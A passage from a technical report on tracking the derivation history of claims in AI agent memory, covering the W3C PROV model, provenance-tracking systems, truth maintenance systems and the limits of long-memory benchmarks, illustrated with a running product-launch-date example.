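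The graph shows who said what and which step used it, but not whether a step needs all of its inputs or only one. The calculation needs both of its inputs and the merge needs only one, yet PROV represents them the same way. If the agent had refused to store a date until Ben confirmed its calculation, the graph could be identical, but the polynomial would be $e_1 \cdot e_2 \cdot e_3$ instead of $e_1 \cdot e_2 + e_3$. PROV lets applications add their own attributes, so a memory could label the merge "any one input is enough". A general PROV tool would preserve the label but not act on it.

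### Rules that a program can check

Cheney, Missier and colleagues (2013), in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*, define when a PROV record is valid. Their rules include these four:

- The generation of an entity comes no later than any use of it.
- Every use of an entity comes no later than its invalidation.
- If one entity derives from another, its generation comes strictly after the other's.
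- Nothing is both an entity and an activity.

A program can check the order of events by drawing an arrow from each event to every event that must not precede it. The record is invalid if the arrows form a loop in which at least one event must come strictly before the next. Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides describe ProvValidator, an online service that checks records against the PROV rules.

These rules can catch some errors in a memory. Suppose Ben repeated the launch date the agent had posted, and the memory has a single entity for that claim. The record would then show that the claim and Ben's message each derive from the other. Each would have to come strictly before the other, so the record would be invalid. Separate entities for the agent's original claim and its later version would remove the loop and show that Ben's message came from the agent's own calculation. But the rules can't catch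 the error if the memory never recorded that Ben was repeating the agent.

The rule about invalidation can miss cases where an agent uses a claim after it was withdrawn. Suppose the vendor withdraws the delivery date and the agent later uses it in a new calculation. A validator ignores clock times, because computers' clocks may disagree, and infers from the rule that the use came before the withdrawal. No other rule places a withdrawal before a use, so the record is still valid. An application may flag the inconsistent times, but the standard does not require it to.

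There is also no rule that an existing claim must end when its source does, so the calculated launch date could stay in memory indefinitely and the record would still be valid.

Cheney and colleagues compare validity to consistency in logic, so a valid record can still be false or incomplete. Deleting every mention of Ana's message from the launch graph would leave the record valid, but it would then show that the agent calculated the date from the email alone. Adding an irrelevant message as a source would also leave the record valid. According to the documentation for prov, a software library for PROV records, a record is someone's account of what happened, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid.

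The Provenance Challenge shows how easily a record can omit an input. Its list of steps gives only the adjustment settings as input to reslice, although reslice must transform the original scan and so presumably reads it. The scan still appears in the history of the final graphic because align_warp also used it. But a record based on the list would be wrong about what reslice used, and no ordering rule would reveal the error.

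There is also no rule that derivation carries through a chain. The launch claim derives from c1, and c1 from the email, but a validator cannot conclude from this that the claim derives from the email. Following the links backwards therefore identifies possible sources, and showing which of them mattered requires other evidence.

### Looking inside the steps

Making each step's operations visible can narrow down the possible sources. *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues, 2012) does this for workflows whose steps are written in Pig Latin, a query language for very large datasets. The paper's system, Lipstick, combines a workflow record with the "plus" and "times" of provenance polynomials.

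Lipstick's main example is a workflow in which a buyer asks four car dealers for a bid. Each dealer's step checks the cars in stock, recent sales and the buyer's earlier requests, and another step picks the lowest bid. A coarse-grained record, which treats steps as black boxes, shows the request, the bids and any sale. Users cannot tell from it, for example, whether a dealer would still have made a sale without a particular Toyota Prius in stock. Lipstick's fine-grained record includes the rows that each step read from its stored data, which earlier runs may have changed. Users can zoom out to hide a step's internal operations or zoom in to see them.

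Fine-grained records are much more precise than coarse-grained ones. In a test with 20,000 cars and a limit of 10,000 workflow runs, each sale depended on about 2% of the stored rows (415 on average) and on two user inputs. A coarse-grained record would have linked each sale to all 20,000 rows and 10,000 inputs. With such a record in an agent's memory, almost any correction would appear to affect almost every claim.

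Recording more detail takes more time. Tracking provenance increased the car workflow's average time per run from 2.7 to 7 seconds with ten runs, and from 3.8 to 11.9 seconds with 100. The overhead was only 16.5% to 35% for workflows that modelled Arctic weather stations. Once the graph was in memory, working out the effects of a deletion usually took less than a millisecond.

Lipstick cannot record what happens inside some steps. The formula for a dealer's bid, for example, was too complex for Pig Latin, so it remained a black box. Lipstick removes a "times" node when any of its inputs is removed, but it removes a black-box node only when all of its inputs are gone. If a black box had calculated the launch date from the email and Ana's rule, deleting the email would leave the date in place. A flat list of sources can cause the same mistake in Zep.

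A result that survives a deletion may also have the wrong value. In one example, a dealer has two Honda Civics, and deleting one leaves the bid in the graph. Amsterdamer and colleagues conclude that the bid does not depend on that car's existence. There would still be a bid without the car, but the price might change because the bid formula uses the number of available cars. Finding the new price would require rerunning the formula.

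### PROV for AI agents

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to workflows in which an AI agent makes some of the decisions. It adds types for agents, the tools they run, model calls, prompts and responses. The record of each call includes the model's name, provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. When a tool relies on a model's response, the record links the tool to that call. Software around the model captures all of this during the call, so the record of prompts and responses doesn't depend on the model's own explanation.

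Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several control options, another step scores them, and an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o chooses one. That choice also becomes an input to the next decision. They describe five queries that the resulting graph supports. One retrieves the prompt and response behind a surprising decision, and another finds the origin of an error and the results it affected. They did not measure how accurately the system answers these queries.

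Each model call is still a black box. Every decision uses the one before it, so tracing a faulty decision at layer 2 forwards leads to every later layer, and a print can have thousands of layers. The trace doesn't show which later layers would have been different without the error.

The same would be true of a call that writes to an agent's memory. PROV-AGENT could record the whole prompt from which Mem0's 2025 algorithm extracts facts and link it to the response. But if the response included "Launch is on 10 March", the link would not show that the date came only from the vendor's email and Ana's rule, not from the other messages in the prompt.

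## Which properties of a derivation history can be checked?

A PROV record can be valid and still false, and a full log of a model call doesn't show which messages the model used. Testing an agent's memory therefore requires defining a correct history for each claim. Seven properties cover the losses described so far: source identification, sufficiency, relevance, independence, record accuracy, change response and persistence. Each property draws on work on databases or workflows, but the list is this report's own synthesis, not an established standard, and one could reasonably divide the properties differently.

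The definitions use four symbols:

- $H$ is the set of source events that the agent has received by the time of the test.
- $c$ is a stored claim.
- $R(c)$ is the collection of source sets in the memory's record, with one set for each line of support. A flat list of sources counts as a single set.
- $W(c)$ is the collection of true witnesses, the minimal subsets of $H$ that are enough to derive $c$.

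A set of events is enough only if it includes every event its members depend on. For the launch date, $W(c)$ is therefore {{e1, e2}, {e3}} if Ben knows the date independently, and {{e1, e2}} if he is repeating the agent's calculation. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below assume that Ben knows the date independently.

### What the record should contain

Source identification means that the claim can be traced to the right events. Every event in $R(c)$ must be in $H$, with its true speaker and date, and each recorded set must be correctly marked as told, observed or inferred. If a value in the claim, such as a name or a date, was copied from an event, $R(c)$ must include that event. The property combines where-provenance with PROV's attribution relation. For example, a record passes if it traces "10 March" to Ben's message as something Ben told the agent, but "Ana said that launch is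 on 10 March" fails because Ana gave only a rule. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) describes a more harmful error of this kind, in which an agent retrieves an isolated summary and tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

Sufficiency means that the recorded sources together support the claim's full meaning. At least one witness must lie within the union of the recorded sets:

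$$\exists\, w \in W(c) : \; w \subseteq \bigcup R(c)$$

*Data Provenance* (Glavic, 2021) uses the same name for the condition that a witness's rows alone are enough to produce the result, which every database witness meets. The record {{e1, e2}} meets this condition, but {{e1}} fails because the vendor's email doesn't give a launch date.

The words "full meaning" matter because a claim can add something that none of its sources contains. "Ana and Ben agreed on 10 March" fits all three events, but none of them shows that the two ever discussed the date. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) divides each memory into "semantic obligations", which are the facts, relations and qualifications that all need support. Its example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", needs evidence that the user moved to Boston, had a new job, and moved because of it.

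A tester also has to read the sources together. Liu and Zhao prove that a checker which scores each source separately and keeps the highest score will reject a jointly supported claim whenever no source passes alone. The launch date is such a claim without Ben's message. These claims are fairly common. In a sample from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, 107 memories were supported by their citations, and 25 of those needed several passages together.

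Sufficiency alone would reward a memory that cites everything. Glavic proves that adding rows to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, as long as new rows can never remove a result. Relevance rules out this padding by requiring every recorded source to belong to some witness:

$$\bigcup R(c) \subseteq \bigcup W(c)$$

The record {{e1, e2}} passes. It fails if the memory adds Ana's message about catering, which happened to be in the same prompt.

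Glavic describes a criterion for relevance called the actual cause. An input is an actual cause if the result survives the removal of some other inputs but is lost when this input is removed too. The vendor's email is an actual cause of the launch date because, once Ben's message is gone, the date no longer follows without the email. This criterion is better than deleting one source at a time and checking whether the claim still follows, which would make all three sources look irrelevant because either Ben's statement or the calculation always remains. When new inputs can never remove a result, the actual causes are exactly the members of its witnesses.

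Independence requires the record to group its sources so that each set in $R(c)$ contains exactly one witness and no two sets contain the same one. This requirement comes from why-provenance, which keeps alternative derivations separate. The record {{e1, e2}, {e3}} passes, but {{e1, e2, e3}} fails because it merges two lines of support. If Ben was repeating the agent, then {{e1, e2}, {e1, e2, e3}} fails because both sets contain the same witness.

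*Stored Is Not Supported* warns that an ungrounded claim can become evidence for itself as an agent repeatedly retrieves and summarises it. To prevent this in their own audit, Liu and Zhao do not count earlier memories as independent evidence for claims derived from the same conversations.

### How the record was made and what happens to it later

Record accuracy means that $R(c)$ contains the events that influenced the agent's write of the claim, grouped as the agent used them. The definition does not use $W(c)$. If the agent calculated the date from e1 and e2, the record {{e1, e2}} is accurate and {{e3}} is not, although both are sufficient. Record accuracy derives from consistency, the guarantee that a provenance trace matches the run it describes.

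Two agents with the same events and the same claim can therefore need different records. Glavic notes a similar tension in databases. Two equivalent queries should normally have the same data dependencies, but someone debugging a query needs to know which parts of the query, as written, produced the result.

Record accuracy is the hardest property to observe. The survey of evidence tracing by Wang and colleagues sorts recorded links by their origin. Software around the model records instrumented links, such as "this message was in the prompt". The agent reports declared links, such as a citation. A person or another model works out inferred links afterwards. Wang and colleagues always class a source's effect on an outcome as inferred, because establishing it takes an experiment, such as rerunning the step without the source. They consider declared links the weakest, since a model may cite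 a passage it didn't use. A tester should therefore report the accuracy of each kind separately.

Change response applies when the agent learns that a source was wrong or no longer holds. After the withdrawal of a set of events $D$, the claim should stand exactly if some witness contains no event of $D$:

$$\exists\, w \in W(c) : \; w \cap D = \emptyset$$

When the vendor withdraws the delivery date, $D$ is {e1}. The agent fails if it then drops the launch date, because Ben's statement still supports it, or if it keeps the launch date after Ben withdraws his statement too. The agent must also leave claims with other sources unchanged. If a different supplier is delivering banners on 3 March, the agent should keep that date, however closely the sentence stating it resembles the withdrawn one.

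A correction test requires more than a yes-or-no answer. It is based on fidelity, the guarantee that a trace predicts the result of rerunning the query on changed inputs. When delivery moves to 5 March, an agent that passes the test derives 12 March and notices the conflict with Ben's date.

A record can pass every earlier test and still lead to a failure here. Suppose the agent calculates the date and then, like Mem0's 2025 algorithm, discards Ben's confirmation as a duplicate. The record {{e1, e2}} is sufficient, relevant and accurate, and it merges nothing, but it is incomplete. An agent that follows it will drop the launch date as soon as the vendor withdraws.

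This also makes change response useful for testing a memory whose records are hidden. Any two different lists of witnesses imply different results for at least one withdrawal. A tester could therefore reconstruct the witnesses that the agent is in effect using for the launch date by trying all eight combinations of withdrawals, each from a fresh copy of the memory. The number of combinations doubles with each additional event, so this is practical only for small cases.

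Persistence means that the other six properties still hold after repeated consolidation. The idea comes from how lineage passes through a chain of operations, from the original rows to the final result. Suppose a later consolidation turns "Launch is on 10 March" into "Launch is in the week of 9 March". The record passes if it still holds {{e1, e2}, {e3}}, but fails if it points only to the earlier memory and the consolidation deleted that memory.

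However, following links backwards is not always enough to find the right answer. If delivery moves to 5 March, the calculated date becomes Thursday 12 March, which is still in the week of 9 March. The rewritten claim therefore keeps both lines of support, although the calculation no longer supports the original claim. The tester has to work out $W(c)$ from the source events for each new wording, because the previous wording may already contain an error. Liu and Zhao found that over four rounds of consolidation, memories increasingly changed the time of an event, or whether it was planned or had already happened.

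The seven properties differ in the access they require:

| Property | What a tester must be able to see or do |
|---|---|
| Source identification | Read the claim's record and the original events, with speakers and dates |
| Sufficiency | Read the full text of the recorded sources and judge them together |
| Relevance | Know every witness, or test sources in combination |
| Independence | Know every witness, and who learned what from whom |
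| Record accuracy | See the model's input at the time of writing, and rerun the write without chosen events |
| Change response | Withdraw or correct events, and compare all claims before and after |
| Persistence | Inspect the memory after every consolidation, and match new claims to old ones |

### Why one score is not enough

Passing one of these tests gives no assurance about the others, as three versions of the launch record show.

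In one version, the agent calculates 10 March from the email and Ana's rule but records no sources. A clean-up program later searches the conversation for a sentence that supports the claim, finds Ben's message and attaches it. The record, {{e3}}, is sufficient and relevant but inaccurate. If the agent miscounted the working days and reached the right date by luck, a reviewer who follows the citation will find Ben's clear statement and have no reason to check the calculation. The agent may then make the same mistake with the next product.

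In another version, the agent has seen only the vendor's email. It assumes that products launch a week after delivery, writes "Launch is on 10 March" and records {{e1}}. The record accurately describes what the agent did, but the email doesn't support the claim. Wang and colleagues' survey calls derivation without support an attributable hallucination. Ana's and Ben's messages may later show that the date is correct, but the agent had no grounds for the date when it wrote the claim.

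Finally, a memory may list e1, e2 and e3 as one set. The list is sufficient and relevant, but like Zep's flat lists of episodes, it doesn't show whether the date is still supported after the vendor's withdrawal.

### Truth maintenance systems

In the 1970s, AI researchers built programs that used recorded reasons to retract beliefs. The best-known early example is Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that in such systems, a problem solver draws inferences and the truth maintenance system stores each one as a justification, which links a conclusion to the statements it was drawn from. The system marks every statement "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). When an assumption fails, the system follows the justifications to find which conclusions have lost their support.

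The launch date would have two justifications: the email combined with Ana's rule, and Ben's statement. After the vendor's withdrawal, the first no longer holds, but the date stays "in" because of Ben's statement. These systems could also handle conclusions that hold unless there is contrary evidence, such as a launch date that stands unless the legal team objects.

De Kleer's own system labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. If the three source events are the assumptions, the launch date's label is {{e1, e2}, {e3}}, the same as its list of witnesses. Checking whether the date holds then takes only a subset test, without marking anything "in" or "out" again. If the email (e1) is withdrawn, the agent still accepts e2 and e3, and {e3} is a subset of {e2, e3}, so the date still holds.

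The labels also let conflicting claims coexist. De Kleer explains that conventional systems required all current beliefs to be consistent, whereas in his design a contradiction affects only claims that depend on the conflicting assumptions. Suppose a new email, e4, moves delivery to 5 March. The date 12 March then has the label {{e4, e2}}, and 10 March still has Ben's {e3}. The system records {e4, e2, e3} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all be true. It keeps both dates and the reasons for each, so an agent could ask Ana and Ben which date is outdated.

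*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its design as a truth maintenance system over natural-language agent memory. A language model judges whether new evidence replaces or contradicts an existing memory, and ordinary code then follows dependency links to the memories built on that memory. Each memory is labeled active, in need of verification, kept only as history, or superseded, instead of "in" or "out". The old text remains available for questions about the past.

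De Kleer describes conventional systems as marking entries temporarily unavailable, not erasing them, so PACMI's preservation of old text is less of a departure than Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest. PACMI also does less than its predecessors in one respect. Its published algorithm changes the state of every memory it reaches along a link without checking for a second line of support. After the vendor's withdrawal, it would therefore mark the launch date as needing verification. This is cautious but unnecessary, because Ben's statement still supports the date.

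The older systems worked because the problem solver reported every inference in a form a program could use, which a language model doesn't do reliably. In PACMI's benchmark, human-designed annotations supply the dependency links between existing memories, and Wang, Liu and colleagues leave finding such links in raw text to future work.

### Where the transfer from databases breaks down

In a database, $W(c)$ has an exact meaning because the query is fixed, so one can run it on any subset of the rows and see whether the result appears. A language model's writing step is not fixed in this way. Given only e1 and e2, a model might write "Launch is on 10 March" on one run and "Launch is five working days after delivery" on another, and neither run shows whether the two events are enough to derive the date.

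One replacement for "derivable" is entailment, meaning that the events, if true, would make the claim true. Liu and Zhao judge entailment by asking three questions about each obligation: whether it has a definite meaning, whether some subset of the passages entails it (and if so, what the minimal subset is), and whether some subset entails its negation. Two model instances answer separately, a third settles disagreements without knowing which instance gave which answer, and a fixed table converts the answers into labels such as "supported" or "contradicted".

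This procedure estimates $W(c)$, and the estimate depends partly on the instructions. When Liu and Zhao revised the wording, the stability of agreement was 0.81 to 0.91 for the separate questions and 0.69 to 0.78 when annotators chose a label directly. The instructions also ask for only one minimal subset, so an annotator could correctly list {e3} for the launch date and never mention {e1, e2}. One subset is enough to establish sufficiency, but testing independence or change response requires all the witnesses.

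Alternatively, a test designer can first specify the facts and rules, have a program calculate every witness, and then turn the facts into messages. This gives an exact answer key for any withdrawal. The test is less realistic, and the designer must also check that the messages convey the intended facts and don't accidentally supply another way to derive the claim.

A generated key is informative only if the memory system has to discover the dependencies itself. In PACMI's benchmark, the correct states follow directly from the graph the system receives as input. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score confirms that the code works but doesn't show that the system is better than one without the graph.

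Paraphrase creates another difficulty in identifying sources, because where-provenance tracks only copied values. If Ben writes "we go live a week from Tuesday" and memory stores "Launch is on 10 March", the agent has copied nothing, although Ben's message is clearly the source. Rewording a database query can also change where-provenance. Cheney and colleagues' survey of database provenance describes DBNotes, a system that solves this milder problem by generating a finite set of equivalent queries that together capture every relevant source location. There is no comparable finite set of paraphrases. A tester can compare exact values after converting dates and names to a standard form, but has to judge the rest by meaning.

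Background knowledge is harder to exclude because it is a source that appears in no record. Even the launch calculation relies on a calendar. If Monday 9 March is a public holiday where Ana works, the fifth working day after delivery is 11 March, and e1 and e2 no longer support the stored date. Liu and Zhao make this dependence explicit by judging entailment relative to a set of background assumptions, $\Gamma$. In the launch example, $\Gamma$ would have to specify which days count as working days. Otherwise, two careful testers could read the same messages and disagree about $W(c)$.

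A model can also add facts from its training. *Stored Is Not Supported* warns that when a stronger model takes over an existing memory, it may embellish unsupported claims with plausible details learned this way. If the launch concerned a famous product, the model might supply the date without reading any of the messages. Formally, when $\Gamma$ alone entails the claim, the empty set is a witness, so no withdrawal can remove the claim.

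In database theory, Cheney and colleagues distinguish a row with an empty lineage, which the query supplied as a constant, from a row with no lineage, which is not in the result. A memory record should likewise distinguish "from the model's general knowledge" from "source unknown". For a test, it is simpler to invent the product, the people and the dates. The model then cannot know the launch date from training, so if the agent still asserts it after every source has been withdrawn, the agent mishandled its memory.

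## Can the standard long-memory benchmarks detect provenance loss?

Developers usually compare memory systems by their scores on shared benchmarks. The agent receives a long history, a tester asks questions about it, and a program or a language model compares each response with a reference answer. These scores do not measure any of the seven properties directly, but losing a claim's derivation history could lower the scores if enough of the questions depend on it.

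### What the benchmarks feed in, ask and score

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of conversations between pairs of language-model agents. Each agent has a persona and a timeline of causally linked life events, and human annotators edited the conversations for consistency. A conversation averages 600 turns and 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) over up to 32 sessions.

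LoCoMo's tasks are answering questions, summarising events and continuing a dialogue that includes images. Maharana and colleagues divide the questions into five types: single-fact, multi-hop (combining several facts), temporal, common-sense or world-knowledge, and adversarial, which the agent should recognise as unanswerable. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap between a response and the reference answer. Later papers often add a language model as judge. For most questions, the dataset also lists the turns that contain the answer.

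Memory researchers often leave out LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which reduces the benchmark from 1,986 questions to 1,540, according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026). *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) justifies the omission by saying that most of the systems it compares do not support these questions, which mainly test whether a system can detect that it has no answer. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (October 2026) still uses the shorter set, "following prior work".

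*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions about a user's chats with an assistant. The agent receives dated sessions one at a time and answers a single question after the last one. The standard histories contain about 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens. The facts needed for an answer are in up to six sessions, usually as passing remarks, and the rest of the history is unrelated chats. The questions cover details that the user or the assistant gave, the user's preferences, facts spread over several sessions, dates, and facts that changed. Thirty questions have a false premise, so the agent should decline to answer.

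A GPT-4o judge receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and outputs yes or no. Its verdicts matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time. Wu and colleagues also labelled where the evidence appears, so a tester can measure how much of it a system retrieves if the system exposes its retrieval results.

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) introduced MemoryAgentBench in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. They split long texts into chunks and feed them to the agent in order, each with an instruction to memorise it. The 2,071 questions test retrieval, learning from examples, understanding of a whole text, and "selective forgetting" (using new facts in place of old ones). All scores compare the agent's output with a reference.

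BEAM covers more kinds of question. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses its 100,000-token version, BEAM-100K, which has 20 conversations and 400 questions in ten categories. The categories include contradictions, updates, event order, summaries and questions the agent should decline to answer. A language model judges each answer by a rubric for its category.

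HaluMem measures whether a memory system hallucinates when extracting memories, when updating them and when answering questions, according to *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A tester can therefore catch a false claim in the store before anyone asks about it.

### How different histories get the same score

Suppose a benchmark has questions $q_1, \dots, q_n$ with reference answers $r_1, \dots, r_n$. An agent with memory $M$ gives the response $A_M(q_i)$ to each question, and its score is

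$$S(M) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(q_i, r_i, A_M(q_i)\big)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the judge accepts the response and 0 otherwise. The memory affects the score only through the responses. Now take a second memory, $M'$, with the same claims but different records of their sources. If the two agents give the same responses, then $S(M) = S(M')$, however much the records differ.

In the launch example, $M$ might record the witnesses {e1, e2} and {e3}, while $M'$ records the vendor as the only source of the date. Both agents give 10 March as the launch date, so they get the same score.

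The argument applies only when the responses are the same. If the agent can't answer a question without the lost history, its score drops. How well a benchmark detects provenance loss therefore depends on how many of its questions need the history, and on whether an agent could get them right some other way. Even then, a low score doesn't by itself show that history was lost, because a poor search or an arithmetic error can also cause a wrong answer.

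In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues likewise note that a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it. They catalogue 26 benchmarks and datasets and find none that evaluates the complete chain of provenance. They built the catalogue by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed some benchmarks or datasets.

Some scoring rules also hide mistakes in a derivation. For questions about time, LongMemEval instructs its judge to accept day counts that are off by one. An agent that counted six working days after delivery instead of five would put the launch on 11 March. If asked how many days separate delivery and launch, it would answer eight instead of seven, and the judge would accept the answer.

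### Questions that depend on the history

Questions about who said something are the most obvious exception. Some LongMemEval questions are about information that the assistant gave, and Wu and colleagues use the example "Which restaurant did you recommend last weekend?" However, if memory contains only one restaurant, the agent can answer correctly without a record of who recommended it. The agent needs that record only if the user also named a restaurant. Paired tests are designed to create this kind of contrast by keeping a claim's wording fixed while changing its source.

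Adversarial questions could also reveal when memory has lost track of who said something. If a question asks why Ben set the five-day rule, the agent should point out that Ana set it, which it can't do if memory dropped her name. Leaving out LoCoMo's adversarial questions therefore removes one of the few ways to detect this loss.

An agent can answer LongMemEval's update questions without keeping any history. The user mentions a new state of affairs and the correct answer is the latest one, so overwriting the old claim is enough. These questions seem close to a test of change response, but the update supplies the new value, as if Ana had written "Launch is now on 12 March". Responding correctly is harder when the vendor moves delivery to 5 March and nobody mentions the launch.

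FactConsolidation, a part of MemoryAgentBench, comes closer to this case. It contains pairs of contradictory facts in which the newer fact has the higher serial number, and Hu and colleagues instruct agents to trust the newer one. Its multi-hop questions, such as where a person's spouse died, require combining several facts. If a newer fact names a different spouse, the answer changes, so an agent that had stored the old conclusion would need a record of the facts behind it.

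An agent that stores only the separate facts can pass the multi-hop test by combining them when the question arrives. All the questions come after the last chunk, so the test can't show whether a stored conclusion changed. GPT-5-mini had the highest score, 28%, while Mem0 scored 2% and Zep 3%. Some of the difficulty comes from length. Another model, o4-mini, scored 80% with 6,000 tokens of facts and 14% with 32,000. A low score is therefore weak evidence of provenance loss. Derived state needs separate tests, partly because systems can rank in the reverse order on them.

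Declining to answer is weak evidence that an agent has preserved a claim's history. When a question concerns something the agent was never told, the agent can pass because its search finds nothing. But if the vendor and Ben both withdrew their statements, "Launch is on 10 March" might still be in memory, and the agent would need the claim's history to know that it should no longer assert the date.

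Retrieval scores are the strongest exception because they compare retrieved sources with labelled ones. Wu and colleagues use recall@k, the share of the labelled evidence that appears in a system's top $k$ results, and NDCG@k, which also rewards placing that evidence near the top. If a system retrieves extracted claims, a tester needs each claim's link to its original session to calculate these metrics, so missing or wrong links would lower the scores.

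Even so, the labels form a flat set. Suppose the labelled evidence for the launch date is e1, e2 and e3. A system that retrieves only the vendor's email (e1) and one that retrieves only Ben's message (e3) both have a recall of one third, although Ben's message is enough to support the date and the email is not. Irrelevant sources also don't lower recall unless they push the evidence out of the top $k$.

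LongMemEval cannot test whether memory preserves the independence of sources, for a different reason. Its annotators checked that no session leaked evidence intended for another, and its filler chats avoid conflicting information. These precautions keep the answer key clean, but they also mean that an answer normally has only one line of support, with no second source to compare it against.

Answer scores can't substitute for retrieval scores either. When Wu and colleagues indexed sessions by extracted facts instead of their full text, recall in the top ten rose from 78.3% to 81.4%, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 51.2%.

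### Do systems with provenance score higher?

If keeping provenance reliably raised answer scores, a high score could be indirect evidence that a system keeps it. MemIR is a good case to examine because Jin and colleagues designed it to prevent what they call provenance-role collapse, in which a memory mixes material with different sources and roles.

MemIR stores verbatim passages, search cues (such as names, times and events), and claims. Every cue and claim must link to at least one passage, and only claims count as facts. If a search finds a passage or a cue, the system passes on the claims linked to it and discards any result without a linked claim. The answering model then receives each selected claim with its evidence.

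On LoCoMo, with GPT-4.1-mini as the underlying model, MemIR scored 89.5% on single-fact questions, against 87.4% for the best rival, and 84.6% on questions about time, against 80.7%. A rival system, NEMORI, did better on multi-hop questions, scoring 74.8% to MemIR's 70.2%. MemIR's lead was larger on BEAM-100K, where it averaged 48.3, against 40.7 for the next system, and scored 32.3 on contradictions, against 20.6.

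To find the source of these gains, Jin and colleagues removed four parts of the system in turn, and they conclude that each part contributes:

| Part removed | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Claims | The answering model reads raw passages instead of concise facts |
| Cues | The search has fewer ways to find a relevant claim |
| The rule that results must pass through a claim | Loosely related text can reach the later stages |
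| Bundles of claims with their evidence | The answering model receives the same kinds of material in a flat form |

Removing the bundles comes closest to testing provenance, but it also changes how the text is organised. No experiment removes the source links while keeping the search and the text fixed. A better control would give the answering model the same claims and passages but attach the passages to the wrong claims. If accuracy stayed the same, the links would not explain the gain. MemIR also combines keyword search with embeddings, reorders the results with a second model and uses a third to select complementary evidence, any of which could raise its scores.

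MemIR's claims also leave out some of the history that a user might need. The prompt for writing them discourages verbs such as "said" and "asked" in favor of the underlying fact, so "Ben said that launch is on 10 March" would become "Launch is on 10 March". A user could then identify the speaker only from the linked passage. Each claim cites one to three passages from one stretch of dialogue and its immediate surroundings, so MemIR would be unlikely to write a claim giving a date calculated from an email and a message sent weeks apart.

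*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system that stores every item with its origin, its time and a pointer to its evidence. It keeps a timeline of events, a graph of people and projects, and a set of curated documents, and searches all three at once. The system scored 95.60% on LongMemEval and 93.60% on the 1,540-question version of LoCoMo.

Zhu and Wu begin with a user who asks what the team decided about a launch date and when that changed. They write that a good answer cites the specific turn for each version. But neither benchmark score includes the citations. The system would still score 95.60% if its answers were the same but every citation pointed to the wrong turn.

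The system does have a citation rule, called the citation lock. The system may cite only items it has opened, and each claim in the answer must have a cited item that supports it. Otherwise, the system must abstain. Zhu and Wu say this structurally excludes fabrication, but software can only guarantee that the system opened an item, not that the item supports the claim. Because the rule requires a single item to support each claim, it would also reject claims that need several items together to support them, the flaw that Liu and Zhao identified in checkers that score sources separately.

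Zhu and Wu removed only one or the other type of search, which lowered the LongMemEval score from 95.2% to between 93.4% and 94.0%. They leave tests without the individual memories to future work and have not tested the system without its source records.

Zhu and Wu's comparison with other systems suggests that provenance matters little for this score. Mastra's Observational Memory repeatedly rewrites a log of observations and, by their account, leaves no way to trace those observations back to their sources. It scored 94.87% on LongMemEval, which differs from their own system's score by about four questions in 500. The two results come from different test setups, so the exact gap means little, but a system can evidently score close to the top without a derivation history.

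### Following one fact at a time

MemTrace replaces the pooled score with repeated questions about the same fact. Long and colleagues took the histories of 20 users from HaluMem and selected 835 "knowledge points", of which 635 are facts about a user and 200 are distractors. They asked about these at up to eight stages as the history grew. For each fact, they asked for its current state, an earlier state and how it had changed. They used the distractors to ask about things the user never mentioned and to ask questions with a false premise. Thirteen systems gave more than 200,000 answers in total.

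Systems with similar totals had different weaknesses. At the last two checkpoints, HippoRAG-v2 averaged 36.5% and Mem-T 35.8%. HippoRAG-v2 scored higher on current states (45.4% against 40.4%), while Mem-T scored higher on how facts had changed (19.8% against 13.4%). Mem0 declined to answer 99.3% of questions about things the user never mentioned, but it corrected only 14.6% of false premises, mostly because it declined to answer those questions too.

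Questions about how a fact changed require a memory to keep the fact's earlier values, but not a record of how each value was derived. An agent could report that the launch moved from 10 to 12 March without knowing that a late delivery was the reason.

Long and colleagues also asked whether systems fail because they can't find the evidence or because they don't use it. For a sample of 300 questions, they ran a simple search for the session containing the evidence. The search missed the session in 21 cases and found it in 279, but the original answer was wrong in 220 of those 279 and right in only 59. When they gave a model the evidence for the questions each system had failed despite a successful search, it answered 80% to 84% correctly. They conclude that the main bottleneck is using evidence, not retrieving it.

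This conclusion may not apply to memory systems that rewrite conversations. The same 279 questions count as "reached" for all 13 systems, so the search apparently did not use each system's own store. If Mem0 discarded a detail while extracting facts, the test would still classify the resulting failure as unused evidence. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the imbalance depends on the retriever. To detect provenance loss, the test would also need to check which evidence each system's stored claims still link to.

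### Is a correct answer enough?

A developer could object that users want correct answers, so a memory that supplies them is good enough. For restaurant recommendations, this is often reasonable. Recording sources also adds overhead, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that writing several types of memory takes extra computation.

But agents also act on claims, and the right action can depend on the source. Suppose the agent has to book a launch venue for 10 March and the deposit is non-refundable. If Ben is in charge of the launch and set the date himself, the agent can pay. If the agent inferred the date from a vendor's estimate, it should ask first or find a refundable booking. The agent would give the same answer to "When is the launch?" in both cases.

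The claim may also need to be retracted later. Without its history, an agent can only guess whether the claim still holds, and some guesses will be wrong. So even a developer who cares only about correct answers has a reason to preserve provenance, unless users ask only about the present.

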